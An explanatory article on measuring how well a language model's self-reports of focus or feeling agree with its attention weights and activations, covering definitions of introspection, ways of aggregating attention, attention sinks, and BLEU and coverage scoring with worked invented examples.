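# Scoring a language model's self-reports against its attention weights and activations

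## What is compared: a model's words about itself and the numbers inside it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce self-reports, which are statements or ratings about their own current state or processing. For example, a model that has just summarised a letter may add that it was concentrating on the date, or a model in a tense conversation may write that it feels uneasy. Researchers with access to the model can record the numbers it computes while it produces those words. A coherence score is any number that expresses how well the self-report agrees with what the researchers recorded.

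People who oversee AI systems would like to ask a model what it is doing and rely on the answer. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models' claims about themselves as consequential and increasingly hard to check by watching behaviour alone. Emilio Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested whether openly available models can tell that someone has altered their internal processing. Ferrara concludes that monitoring can use a signal in the model's internals, but that asking the model has so far provided none. Welfare assessments, which try to establish whether a model has feelings or interests that deserve consideration, face the same problem. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* explains that the better the evidence that a system can introspect, the more one might trust what it says about its feelings.

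### Tokens, attention weights and activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word is one token and the full stop is ignored, the sentence "The trial starts on Friday and the witness is missing." has ten tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the ten vectors through a series of layers, each of which adjusts them. An activation is the vector the model holds for one token at one layer. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) examined OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per token at each layer. Its activations for the ten-word sentence therefore contain about 3.3 million numbers.

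Each layer adjusts a token's vector using two kinds of component, attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons. Ji-An and colleagues' *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the vector as a shared channel that each component reads from and adds the result of its computation back to. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while multi-layer perceptrons, small networks alongside the heads, work only on the current token's vector.

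An attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that one attention head gives to an earlier token when it processes the current one (the current token gets a share as well). Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) go through the calculation. When the model reaches "missing", the head computes a query vector *q* for that word and a key vector *k* for every token so far. The dot product of the query with each key measures how similar the two are. The head divides each product by the square root of the key's length *d*, which keeps the values from growing too large, and then applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

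$$w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

If, for example, the scores are 2 for "witness", 1 for "is" and 0 for "Friday", and all others are too low to matter, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head mixes information from the tokens in those proportions and adds the mixture to the vector for "missing".

Every layer contains many heads, each with its own attention weights for the same sentence, and *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that a single head cannot do very much by itself. Still, it is understandable that people read these weights as a record of focus. In a textbook illustration on Rose-Hulman (2024) slides, the word "it" draws heavily on "animal", the noun it stands for.

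### A report of focus and a report of feeling

Suppose a user now asks the model what it had been focusing on, and the model answers, "I was concentrating on the date." This is a claim about which part of the text mattered, so the obvious check is whether the attention heads gave "Friday" a large share of their weight while the model was producing its earlier answer.

The report "I feel uneasy" must be compared with something else, because unease is not a token in the sentence. Researchers look for it in the activations, usually with a probe, a simple readout trained to detect a concept. A related method computes a direction for the concept. Rubin and colleagues needed such directions to alter a model. They recorded its activations on a concept word in the phrase "Here is a word:", averaged them, subtracted the average for 99 other words and scaled the result to length 1. The same procedure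 with the word "uneasy" would give a direction *v*, and the dot product of *v* with the activation at "missing" would measure how strongly that activation represents unease.

That product may not measure a state of the model. A missing witness is worrying to read about, and the direction might respond only to the worrying content of the text. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes the same problem in a creature trained to call out when it sees red. The creature could be responding to a red apple or to its own experience of redness, and its behaviour alone can hardly show which. A probe for unease has this problem however accurate it is on its training examples.

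### The measurement in five steps

Both comparisons follow the same procedure.

1. Elicit the report. The researcher puts a fixed question to the model and collects either free text ("I was concentrating on the date") or a rating, such as unease on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Read the internal reference, meaning the attention weights or activations that will serve as the standard. This takes decisions about which layers, heads and token positions to include, and different decisions can give different answers.
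3. Bring the two into a comparable form. "The date" and "Friday" have no word in common, and a rating out of 10 is on a different scale from a dot product.
4. Score the agreement, for instance as the share of heavily attended tokens that the report mentions, or as the correlation between ratings and probe readings over many conversations.
5. Compare the score with a baseline: guessing, a sham run in which the researchers altered nothing, or the score of an outsider who saw only the text.

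Rubin and colleagues' experiment goes through all five steps in an unusually clean setting. They gave OLMo nine numbered sentences, altered its activations over one of them and asked which one. They had chosen the sentence, so they knew the right answer, and a probe on the activations gave a second, independent reading. The answer, probe reading and truth are all digits from 1 to 9, so step 3 takes no work. Early in the 32B model's training, after 8.4 billion tokens of text, the probe reading was correct in 98.3% of trials, while the model's own answers were correct in 11.1%, the same as guessing. In the released base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. A model's self-report can therefore score low even when the information is present in its activations. The score also depends on the set-up. When the researchers altered the activations at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's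 accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

### Accuracy, and what introspection adds to it

Whether a good score would count as introspection depends on how introspection is defined, and there is no agreed definition even for people. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) recounts that some philosophers and psychologists tie it closely to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion. Most work on language models uses functional definitions that leave consciousness out.

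The most permissive definition of introspection comes from Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a model's report about its own inner workings as introspection if the report is correct and a "causal process" leads from those workings to the report. In one of their two examples, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process in six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini cannot read anything aloud, and Comșa and Shanahan attribute the whole description to imitation of the human writers in its training data.

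Comșa and Shanahan's other case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Gemini has no direct access to this setting. They asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge the temperature used. It wrote a flat statement of fact and answered "LOW" at a low temperature, and wrote a florid sentence and answered "HIGH" at a high one. They accept this as minimal introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence and the model reached its answer by reasoning about the sentence's style. They do not claim that the model is reliably right, and some of its answers in their other samples are wrong.

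Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asks for more and sets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the description causally depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the model and does not pass through text the model has already produced.
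- Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers the fact about its own state before or while it reports it, and does not simply turn the state into words.

Gemini's temperature verdict satisfies Comșa and Shanahan's definition but fails Lindsey's third criterion, because the temperature setting affects the verdict only through the sentence about elephants. Lindsey illustrates the fourth criterion with a model whose neurons someone has stimulated so that it tends to say "love". Asked for its thoughts, the model begins "I am thinking about" and adds "love" because it already tended to say that word, with no recognition of the thought until it has produced the word. Kalfus (2026), in *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)*, a small experiment on emotion reports, guards against this by adding the emotion's direction only while the model processes a prepared answer on a dull topic,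 such as how a doorknob latch works, and asking about feelings afterwards. Lindsey acknowledges that his own experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

A coherence score is evidence of accuracy, but not of the criteria listed after it. In Lindsey's example, a model correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Reports of focus may have the same explanation. If a model has learned from human writing that readers of legal notices attend to dates, and its heads do usually give dates a large weight, then "I was concentrating on the date" will repeatedly match the weights even if the model has no access to its attention. *Introspection in LLMs*, a proposal posted on a discussion forum, excludes such cases from its definition of introspection, which requires the representation to arise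 on the spot rather than be recalled as a stored fact about oneself.

Testing the other criteria takes a more complex experiment. Lindsey tests grounding by adding a concept's pattern to the activations and checking whether the answer changes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies his criteria to a single task in which the model must say whether, and at which position, someone has altered its processing. To measure accuracy, it counts correct answers of "none" separately from correct positions. To test grounding, it compares altered with unaltered runs and varies the position of the alteration. The task meets the internality criterion because the model has produced no earlier text about its decision from which it could infer the alteration.

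### Consistent reports can still be wrong

A model's self-reports can be consistent without being accurate. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) repeated the temperature test on four GPT and Gemini models at settings from 0 to 2, and varied whether the prompt asked for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. These models would therefore have scored very well on a test that measured only how well their reports agreed with each other.

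In Ferrara's benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave the same answer on every valid trial when asked whether anything had changed. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than a randomly chosen sham run, was therefore exactly 0.500, no better than guessing. But the model's confidence in this answer was lower on altered runs and separated them from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647, so it carried some information that was missing from the yes-or-no answers.

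### Is the lightweight notion introspection at all?

Comșa and Shanahan call their own definition of introspection "lightweight", and Song and colleagues argue that it is too weak. In their counterexample, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake, and the person correctly says they have a fever. The report is accurate and causally connected to the body, but nobody would call it introspection. Song and colleagues also require privileged access, which means the model must learn about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without that, they argue, asking the model is no better than asking an external evaluator.

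Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, doubts that the word "introspection" applies to current models. She argues that introspection takes time and needs a subject who persists through it, whereas a chatbot carries only a written record of the conversation from one turn to the next. People who introspect also cannot be mistaken about whose state they have found, so nobody wonders, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" A model that judges its sampling temperature from a paragraph it wrote could judge another system's paragraph in the same way, so it could be mistaken about whose temperature it is judging. Finally, she argues that if monitoring, communicating and acting on one's own states were enough for introspection, a network of smart thermostats would qualify and the word would no longer be useful.

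Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe a case that also poses a problem for stricter definitions. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a vector passed some threshold could detect alterations reliably. The internal state would directly cause the output, but nothing would be monitoring that state as a state. They conclude that accuracy cannot settle whether a model introspects, and that researchers need evidence about how the model is organised inside.

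Comșa and Shanahan defend the lightweight notion by arguing that the demanding picture is contested for humans too. According to one family of theories, people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by applying a theory of mind to their own behaviour, and the lightweight notion matches those theories. Its testability is probably the stronger point in its favour. An experimenter can check whether a report is correct and whether it changes when the state does, but no measurement of activations will show whether a model is a persisting subject. Part of Zakharova's objection can be tested in the same way. She suggests checking whether models judge their own output more accurately than they judge other models' output. Song and colleagues ran such a comparison for temperature and found no advantage.

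The phrase "causal process" makes the definition too broad. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that it is easy to think of causal routes that should not count, and the thermometer is one example. It also grants that these definitions may pick out interesting abilities even where they miss the ordinary meaning of "introspection". A researcher who relies on the lightweight definition therefore has to specify which causal route from state to report would count, and then show that the report was produced that way.

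## Attention weights as the reference for reports of focus

To score the report "I was concentrating on the date", a researcher needs a single ranking of the input tokens by attention, but a model does not contain one. Each head in each layer produces its own matrix of weights, with a row for every position and a column for every token that position can attend to. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, has 336 heads, so for the ten-token sentence about the missing witness it produces 336 matrices with 55 usable weights each, or 18,480 numbers. The researcher has to reduce these to ten, one per token, and how they do so can determine whether the report counts as correct.

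### From the matrices to one score per token

The simplest reduction is a mean:

$$\bar a_s = \frac{1}{|T|\,L\,H}\sum_{t \in T}\,\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\,\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,s}$$

Here $A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,s}$ is the weight that head *h* in layer *ℓ* gives to token *s* while the model processes position *t*. *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of heads per layer, and *T* the set of positions the researcher includes.

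*T* depends on what the report is about. If the model is describing what it focused on while answering, *T* should contain the positions of the answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, average over these positions. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, average over every position in a document, which measures how a model reads a text rather than how it answers a question about it.

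Averaging over the whole text biases the result against late tokens, because a token can receive attention only from its own position and later ones. In the ten-token sentence, "The" can receive attention from all ten positions, but "missing" only from the last. If "missing" gets a weight of 0.3 there, its average over ten positions is 0.03. Dividing by the number of positions that could have attended to it, which is one, gives 0.3.

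The choice of heads and layers matters just as much. Suppose a very small model has two heads in its first layer and one in its second, and at the single position of its answer only four tokens receive any weight:

| Token | Layer 1, head 1 | Layer 1, head 2 | Layer 2, head 3 | Mean | Maximum | Mean without "The", each head rescaled to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 | – |
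| Friday | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| witness | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| missing | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

If the researcher ignores "The", both the maximum and the last layer alone rank "Friday" first, so the report about the date is correct by either measure. The mean ranks "witness" first. After rescaling, "Friday" comes last. A maximum can detect a single specialised head whose effect would be hidden in a mean, but in a model with hundreds of heads, almost any token may get the highest weight from one of them. The last layer is closest to the output, but by then the vector at "Friday" also contains information that earlier layers brought in from other tokens.

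Finally, the researcher has to merge tokens into words, because people and models name words when they report their focus. The *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which compares models' attention with human readers' eye movements, includes a typical procedure: averaging the heads within each layer, leaving out special tokens such as the markers around an instruction, normalising within the sentence, and combining tokens into words. If combining means summing the tokens' weights, a rare name that the model splits into four tokens has an advantage over a common word that is a single token. Taking the mean removes that advantage.

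None of these choices is wrong in itself, but researchers have to make them before reading the reports. Otherwise, they can nearly always find a ranking that agrees with the reports.

### Attention sinks

"The" has the highest mean in the table although it carries almost no information, and real models show the same pattern. A token that receives a large weight regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink, and it is usually the first token of the text. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) shows that some heads in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, give the first token much of their attention even though it contributes very little to the result.

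This is possible because the information a head copies from a token is itself a vector, called the value vector. A short value vector adds little even with a large weight, and vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weight allows for both:

$$c_s = a_s \cdot \frac{\lVert v_s \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(o, v_s)$$

Here $a_s$ is the attention weight, $v_s$ the value vector and $o$ the sum that the attention step outputs. For example, a first token with a weight of 0.6, a relative length of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.2 contributes 0.012. If "Friday" has a weight of only 0.2 but a relative length of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8, it contributes 0.24, twenty times as much.

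Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens in four ways, set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse each model became at predicting the text. Contribution weights were the best guide to which tokens mattered, raw attention weights were the worst, and two measures that use the length of the value vector fell in between.

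They left sinks out of this comparison because deleting a sink damages a model far more than the sink's meaning would explain. Their analysis suggests that the damage occurs because sinks, though they don't supply content, push against the direction of the other tokens and so suppress weak contributions to the output.

A report of focus is about content, so it makes sense to drop sinks from the reference, but the method affects the ranking. In the table, head 1 puts 0.80 of its attention on "The", perhaps because it has little to do in this sentence. Rescaling its remaining 0.20 to sum to 1 gives it as much influence as head 3, which moves "Friday" to last place. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector the head copies, as Maiorca and colleagues do, reduces the sink's score without giving idle heads more influence.

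### High attention need not mean influence

The dispute over whether attention explains what a model does goes back to 2019, when most of the models studied had a single attention layer on top of an older type of network. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace compared attention weights with other measures of importance, such as gradients, which show how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. According to a summary by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the weights did not correlate well with these measures and could often be manipulated without substantially changing the output.

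Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a second set of weights with the same output shows only that an explanation is not unique. Weights altered for one example are also not weights that the trained model would have produced.

Whether attention weights are the right reference for a self-report such as "I was concentrating on the date" depends on what the report means. Most users would probably take it to mean that the date shaped the answer, in which case the researcher needs evidence of that influence. If it means instead that the heads gave "Friday" a large share of their weight, attention is the right reference by definition.

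Capitalising words can shift a model's attention without changing what a text says. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) wrote the part of a text that contained the answer in capitals and the rest in lower case. This concentrated attention on the capitalised words in every text model they tested that does not reason at length before answering, but accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. More attention to the right words therefore need not produce a better answer. The result is only indirect evidence about attention's influence on answers, since odd capitalisation may also make a text harder for a model to process.

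Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured influence directly, counting a token as influential if removing it made the model's answer less probable. In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, reads a report of an American football game and answers that the kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards, adding that he made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended to exactly those three numbers in the report, while two heads in other layers attended to seemingly unrelated words. The attention averaged over all heads was highest on a token that looks arbitrary.

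Their solution is to learn how far to trust each head. The score of a token becomes a weighted sum,

$$w_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar a^{(\ell,h)}_s$$

where $\bar a^{(\ell,h)}_s$ is one head's attention to the token, averaged over the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a coefficient for that head. To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and ran the model 32 times on each, hiding a random half of the tokens every time. They then chose the coefficients whose predictions correlated best with the changes in the answer's probability. The training costs about 64,000 runs, but scoring a new answer afterwards takes less time than running the model once.

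On new examples, the learned weighting consistently beat plain averaging and was about as accurate as methods that hide tokens dozens of times for every answer. Plain averaging did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Earlier work by the same group had found averaged attention accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others, so a researcher cannot assume that it works for an untested model, and when a report disagrees with averaged attention, the average may be wrong.

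Removal tests also involve design choices that can affect their results. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a common test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. A method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about 60% of the words and one whose scores average 0.2 keeps about 20%, so the first can score higher simply because the model sees more of the text. Huang and Chan correct this by transforming the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words.

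### Models largely agree on which tokens receive attention

Even when a model's report matches a well-chosen reference, we don't know how the model arrived at it. Maiorca and colleagues compared attention across 67 open models from 38 families, with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, using 850 natural documents from 17 domains. For every head, they averaged the attention to each token over the whole document and multiplied it by the length of the vector the head copies from that token. They then summed these values across heads to get one number per token, which they call per-token marginal attention.

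Because the models split text differently, the researchers spread each token's value over its characters. They also removed the effect of position, since early tokens score higher in every model, and then computed rank correlations. A model's profile correlated at 0.87 with the average profile of the other 66 models. Two individual models correlated at 0.76 on average, and pairs from different laboratories with different training data reached 0.755. When the average profile came from a different document, the correlation was 0.02, so the agreement depends on the particular text. Deleting punctuation and spaces raised the original correlation slightly, so they do not explain the agreement. With plain attention weights, unadjusted for value vectors, the correlation was 0.86.

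Different models' attention profiles probably agree because the models have learned to predict the same language. Maiorca and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between one small model's attention profile and a direct measure of how sensitive its outputs are to each input token. They also proved that two models with nearly the same next-token predictions must have similar sensitivities if the models respond smoothly to small changes and meet two conditions on how predictions depend on earlier tokens. During one model's training, its agreement with other models was near zero until it could predict text better than simple statistics of word pairs. Even models without attention heads had sensitivity profiles that matched the other models' attention about as well as an ordinary model's did.

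A model can name the words it attended to most without access to its attention weights, because it knows which words matter in a text, such as the dates in a legal notice. This is a serious problem for scoring reports of focus. To show that it has such access, a model must score higher than another model would when guessing which words the first model attended to most.

A human reader might also guess a model's attention weights fairly well. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) note in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* that the attention of language models often correlates with where people look when they read.

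Finer details of attention leave more room for privileged access than the shared profile, which is an average over all heads and a whole document, mostly in English and at most 2,048 tokens long. The attention behind one particular answer may differ more between models. How much each head contributes does differ. The profile over heads correlated at only 0.37 between models of different architectures, compared with 0.95 between one document and the average of the others within the same model. But because this profile hardly changes from one document to the next, a model could in principle have learned it as a fixed fact about itself and report it without accessing its current attention weights.

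### Reports given as word lists or weights

If the model answers in free text, the researcher first has to match its words to tokens, for example with BLEU or coverage. Asking for a list of words or a weight for each word avoids this step, and the report can then be set directly against the reference with one of three measures:

- Top-k overlap is the share of the *k* highest-ranked words that the two lists have in common.
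- Rank correlation runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two sets of shares *P* and *Q* through their average *M*. With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares without any overlap:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_s P_s \log_2\frac{P_s}{M_s} + \tfrac12 \sum_s Q_s \log_2\frac{Q_s}{M_s}$$

Suppose a model reports weights of 0.6 for "Friday", 0.3 for "witness" and 0.1 for "missing", and the reference is the last column of the table. The top-1 overlap is 0 and the top-2 overlap is one half. The rank correlation is −0.5, which suggests that the report is worse than a random ranking. The divergence is only 0.12, which looks like a fairly good match, but it is low because the report and the reference spread their weight over the same three words, as almost any two reports about a short sentence would.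 A divergence therefore means little without knowing what an uninformed report would score.

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, were among the first to elicit reports of focus. They gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. They also asked it to rate the importance of every word from −1 to 1 or, in other runs, to give a short list of the most important words. ChatGPT's attention weights are not public, so they compared its reports with the results of two methods that remove words from the input. Occlusion deletes one word at a time, while LIME deletes random groups of words and estimates each word's effect by regression.

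The reports did about as well as the removal methods on the usual tests of faithfulness. For instance, when the model rated the words before giving its verdict, deleting those it had rated highest lowered its stated confidence by 0.19, compared with 0.15 for occlusion and 0.17 for LIME. But the reports agreed poorly with both methods, which also agreed poorly with each other.

The coarseness of the scores explains part of this. A sentence had 18.2 words on average, but the model used only 2.72 different importance values per sentence when it gave them before its verdict, and 5.69 when it gave them afterwards. Occlusion scores were no finer. Deleting a single word often left the model's stated confidence unchanged, so the score was exactly zero for 82.6% of words when the importance values came before the verdict and 54.5% when they came after. With so many ties, a rank correlation depends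 largely on how the researcher breaks them. Asking for a report also reduced accuracy on the task, from 92% when the model only classified the sentence to 88% when it explained its verdict afterwards and 85% when it explained first.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, used open models, which gave them access to attention weights and gradients. They tested Meta's Llama 3 and two sizes of Google's Gemma, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on 200 food recall notices and 200 excerpts from film reviews. After each classification, they asked the model which phrases had influenced its answer most. Llama 3, for example, labelled one review negative and named the phrase "Alas, these are only hints." The researchers gave tokens in the named phrases a score of 1 and all others almost 0. They then correlated these scores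 with several internal references, including last-layer attention, with each weight multiplied by its gradient, and the gradient multiplied by the input.

On the recall notices, where one or two words such as "salmonella" decide the answer, the reports correlated with the gradient reference in all three models but with the attention reference only in Llama 3. On the film reviews they correlated with neither reference, though they did correlate to varying degrees with phrases that human annotators had marked. Whether the reports matched an internal reference depended on whether the human annotations matched it too. Randl and colleagues conclude that the reports imitate human judgement and agree with the models' internals only where human judgement and the internals pick out the same obvious words. The conclusion fits their data, although lists of named and unnamed words are a coarse measure,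 and internal measures often give high scores to punctuation, which no person or model would mention.

More recent work has largely replaced attention with measures of influence. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) examines whether a model's explanations mention the concepts that most affect its answers, and finds patterns of unfaithfulness in three models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compares the features behind a decision with those behind its explanation, and describes attention-based scores as simple but often unreliable. *NeuroFaith* (2025) warns that checking for this kind of agreement can miss unfaithful explanations. This is plausible because an explanation can draw on the right words and still misdescribe how the model used them.

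*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compares models' reports of which features of a record mattered most with their reports of which changes would have reversed their decision. ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1 often proposed changes to features that they had not ranked as important, while Claude-4.6 was more consistent. If a model's two reports contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but as with the reports of sampling temperature, consistency doesn't show that they are correct.

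Researchers can also train models to give reports that agree with the reference. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) finds the most influential word in each text by deleting words, then trains models to name it. Scores may improve after such training because the model has gained access to its own processing or because it has learned which kinds of words tend to be influential, and the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

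*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the removal tests are unsuitable for self-explanations, partly because small changes to the prompt that are unrelated to the explanation can change a model's answer. Even asking for an explanation can change the answer, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

### A proposal to test models of attention

In all these comparisons, the researcher observes a match and has to guess its cause. In the 2026 position paper *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues propose intervening instead. They start from attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano developed for the human brain. According to the theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a rough model of the body's position, and uses it to predict and control what it attends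 to. The theory also holds that people's reports of their own awareness draw on this model rather than on attention itself.

The theory implies that a language model's report of focus could be grounded without matching the attention weights in detail, because it would describe a summary of them. In the proposed test, researchers first look inside the model for a variable that appears to represent its own attention. They then disturb that variable and check whether the model's priorities and its report both shift in the predicted way. If the reports only imitate the training data, they should not shift in step with the priorities.

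The paper contains no experiment and does not name a candidate variable in any language model. The support it cites for attention schemas comes mainly from small artificial agents that cooperated better when their designers gave them a direct signal of their own and others' attention. The paper presents the idea as a test for consciousness, with the caveat that a model of attention would not be sufficient for subjective experience. The idea is useful as a test of grounding regardless of one's views on consciousness.

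The disturbance would have to happen inside the model. Writing "FRIDAY" in capitals also moves attention, but a model that then reported focusing on Friday could have inferred this from the capitals. Normandale and colleagues also use "attention" to mean something broader than the weights of individual heads, namely a changing order of priorities that shapes later processing. To run the test, a researcher would first have to decide how to measure those priorities, and an average over all heads would be a poor choice for a model like Phi-3.5-mini.

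## Scoring by shared words: BLEU and coverage

Models usually describe their focus in sentences. The simplest way to score a sentence against a ranking of tokens is to turn the ranking into a short text and count the words the two share. Translation researchers have compared texts this way since the early 2000s, mainly with a measure called BLEU. No published study seems to have used BLEU to score a model's self-reports against its attention weights, so the procedure below is a possible approach rather than an established test.

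### From a ranking to a reference text

The procedure starts from one attention score per word, with attention sinks removed and split words merged. The researcher lists the highest-scoring words in order of weight and uses this list as the reference text, in place of the human translation that BLEU was designed for.

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe how BLEU works. It compares n-grams, which are sequences of *n* adjacent words. For each *n*, the clipped precision is the share of n-grams in the report that also occur in the reference text:

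$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{report}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_g \text{count}_{\text{report}}(g)}$$

The minimum in the formula, called clipping, prevents a text from scoring well by repetition. If a report contained only the word "insulin", six times, and the reference contained it once, the single-word precision would be 1/6 instead of 1.

BLEU-*N* is the geometric mean of the precisions for sequences of up to *N* words, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

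$$\text{BLEU-}N = \text{BP} \cdot \Big(\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_n\Big)^{1/N}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

Here *c* is the length of the report in words and *r* the length of the reference. Papineni and colleagues use *N* = 4. They include no separate penalty for long texts because every extra word not in the reference already lowers the precision.

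Coverage divides by the reference instead of the report. If *S* is the set of words in the reference text and *M* the set of those that the report mentions, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{weighted coverage} = \sum_{s \in M} a_s$$

where $a_s$ is the share of attention that went to word *s*. The shares of all words in the input add up to 1.

### An invented example

Suppose a model has read the sentence "The nurse forgot the insulin, so the patient collapsed before noon". Both the sentence and the following weights are invented: insulin 0.30, forgot 0.20, patient 0.15, collapsed 0.15, nurse 0.10, noon 0.05 and all other words together 0.05. The reference text is then "insulin forgot patient collapsed nurse noon". Three possible reports get these scores:

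| Report | Shared words | Coverage | Weighted coverage | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I focused on the missed diabetes medication and its consequence" | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: "I focused on the nurse, the patient and noon" | nurse, patient, noon | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C: "I did not attend to insulin, forgot or collapsed" | insulin, forgot, collapsed | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

Report C has nine words, and three of them are in the reference, so $p_1$ is 3/9. Ignoring the comma, it has eight pairs of adjacent words, and one of them, "insulin forgot", is in the reference, so $p_2$ is 1/8. The report is longer than the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1 and the score is the square root of 1/3 × 1/8, or about 0.20. Report B has the same $p_1$ but no matching pair, so its $p_2$ is 0, which makes the geometric mean 0. Plain BLEU-4 is 0 for all three reports because none of them shares a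 three-word sequence with the reference.

Report A best describes where the attention went. Half of the attention went to "insulin" and "forgot", which together refer to the missed medication, and another 30% went to the patient's collapse. Yet report A scores 0 on every measure. Report C has the highest weighted coverage and BLEU-2, even though it says the model did not attend to three words that received 65% of the attention.

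### Why the scores come out backwards

Report A fails because it paraphrases. Even professional translators often choose different words for the same thing. Papineni and colleagues also tested a measure much like coverage, which only checks whether a translation contains the right names of people, places and organisations. Human translators agreed on these names only about 80% of the time when translating from Romance languages and about 60% from Arabic or Chinese.

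Translation researchers can allow for this by using several reference translations. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) describes an English-Finnish system whose output scored 22.04 out of 100 with one reference and 25.25 with two. A researcher could likewise write several paraphrases of the top-ranked words, including "missed diabetes medication". But the attention weights don't determine which paraphrases are acceptable, so the score would partly measure agreement with the researcher's interpretation.

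Negation causes the opposite error. "Not" is one more unmatched word in report C, so it lowers BLEU slightly and leaves coverage unchanged. An experiment by Randl and colleagues shows that word overlap can stay high when the meaning changes. They asked models to edit a text as little as possible so that the models would classify it differently. Llama 3's successful rewrites had an average BLEU-1 of 0.89 with the original food recall notices and 0.83 with the original film reviews.

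A researcher could look for negations separately. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh, 2023) counts a sentence as negated if a grammar parser labels one of its words as a negation. This would catch report C but probably not "I ignored the insulin". Replacing BLEU with a measure based on a neural network is not enough either. In one of the paper's examples, BLEURT-20, which is such a measure, gave 0.67 to a sentence that paraphrased the reference but negated it.

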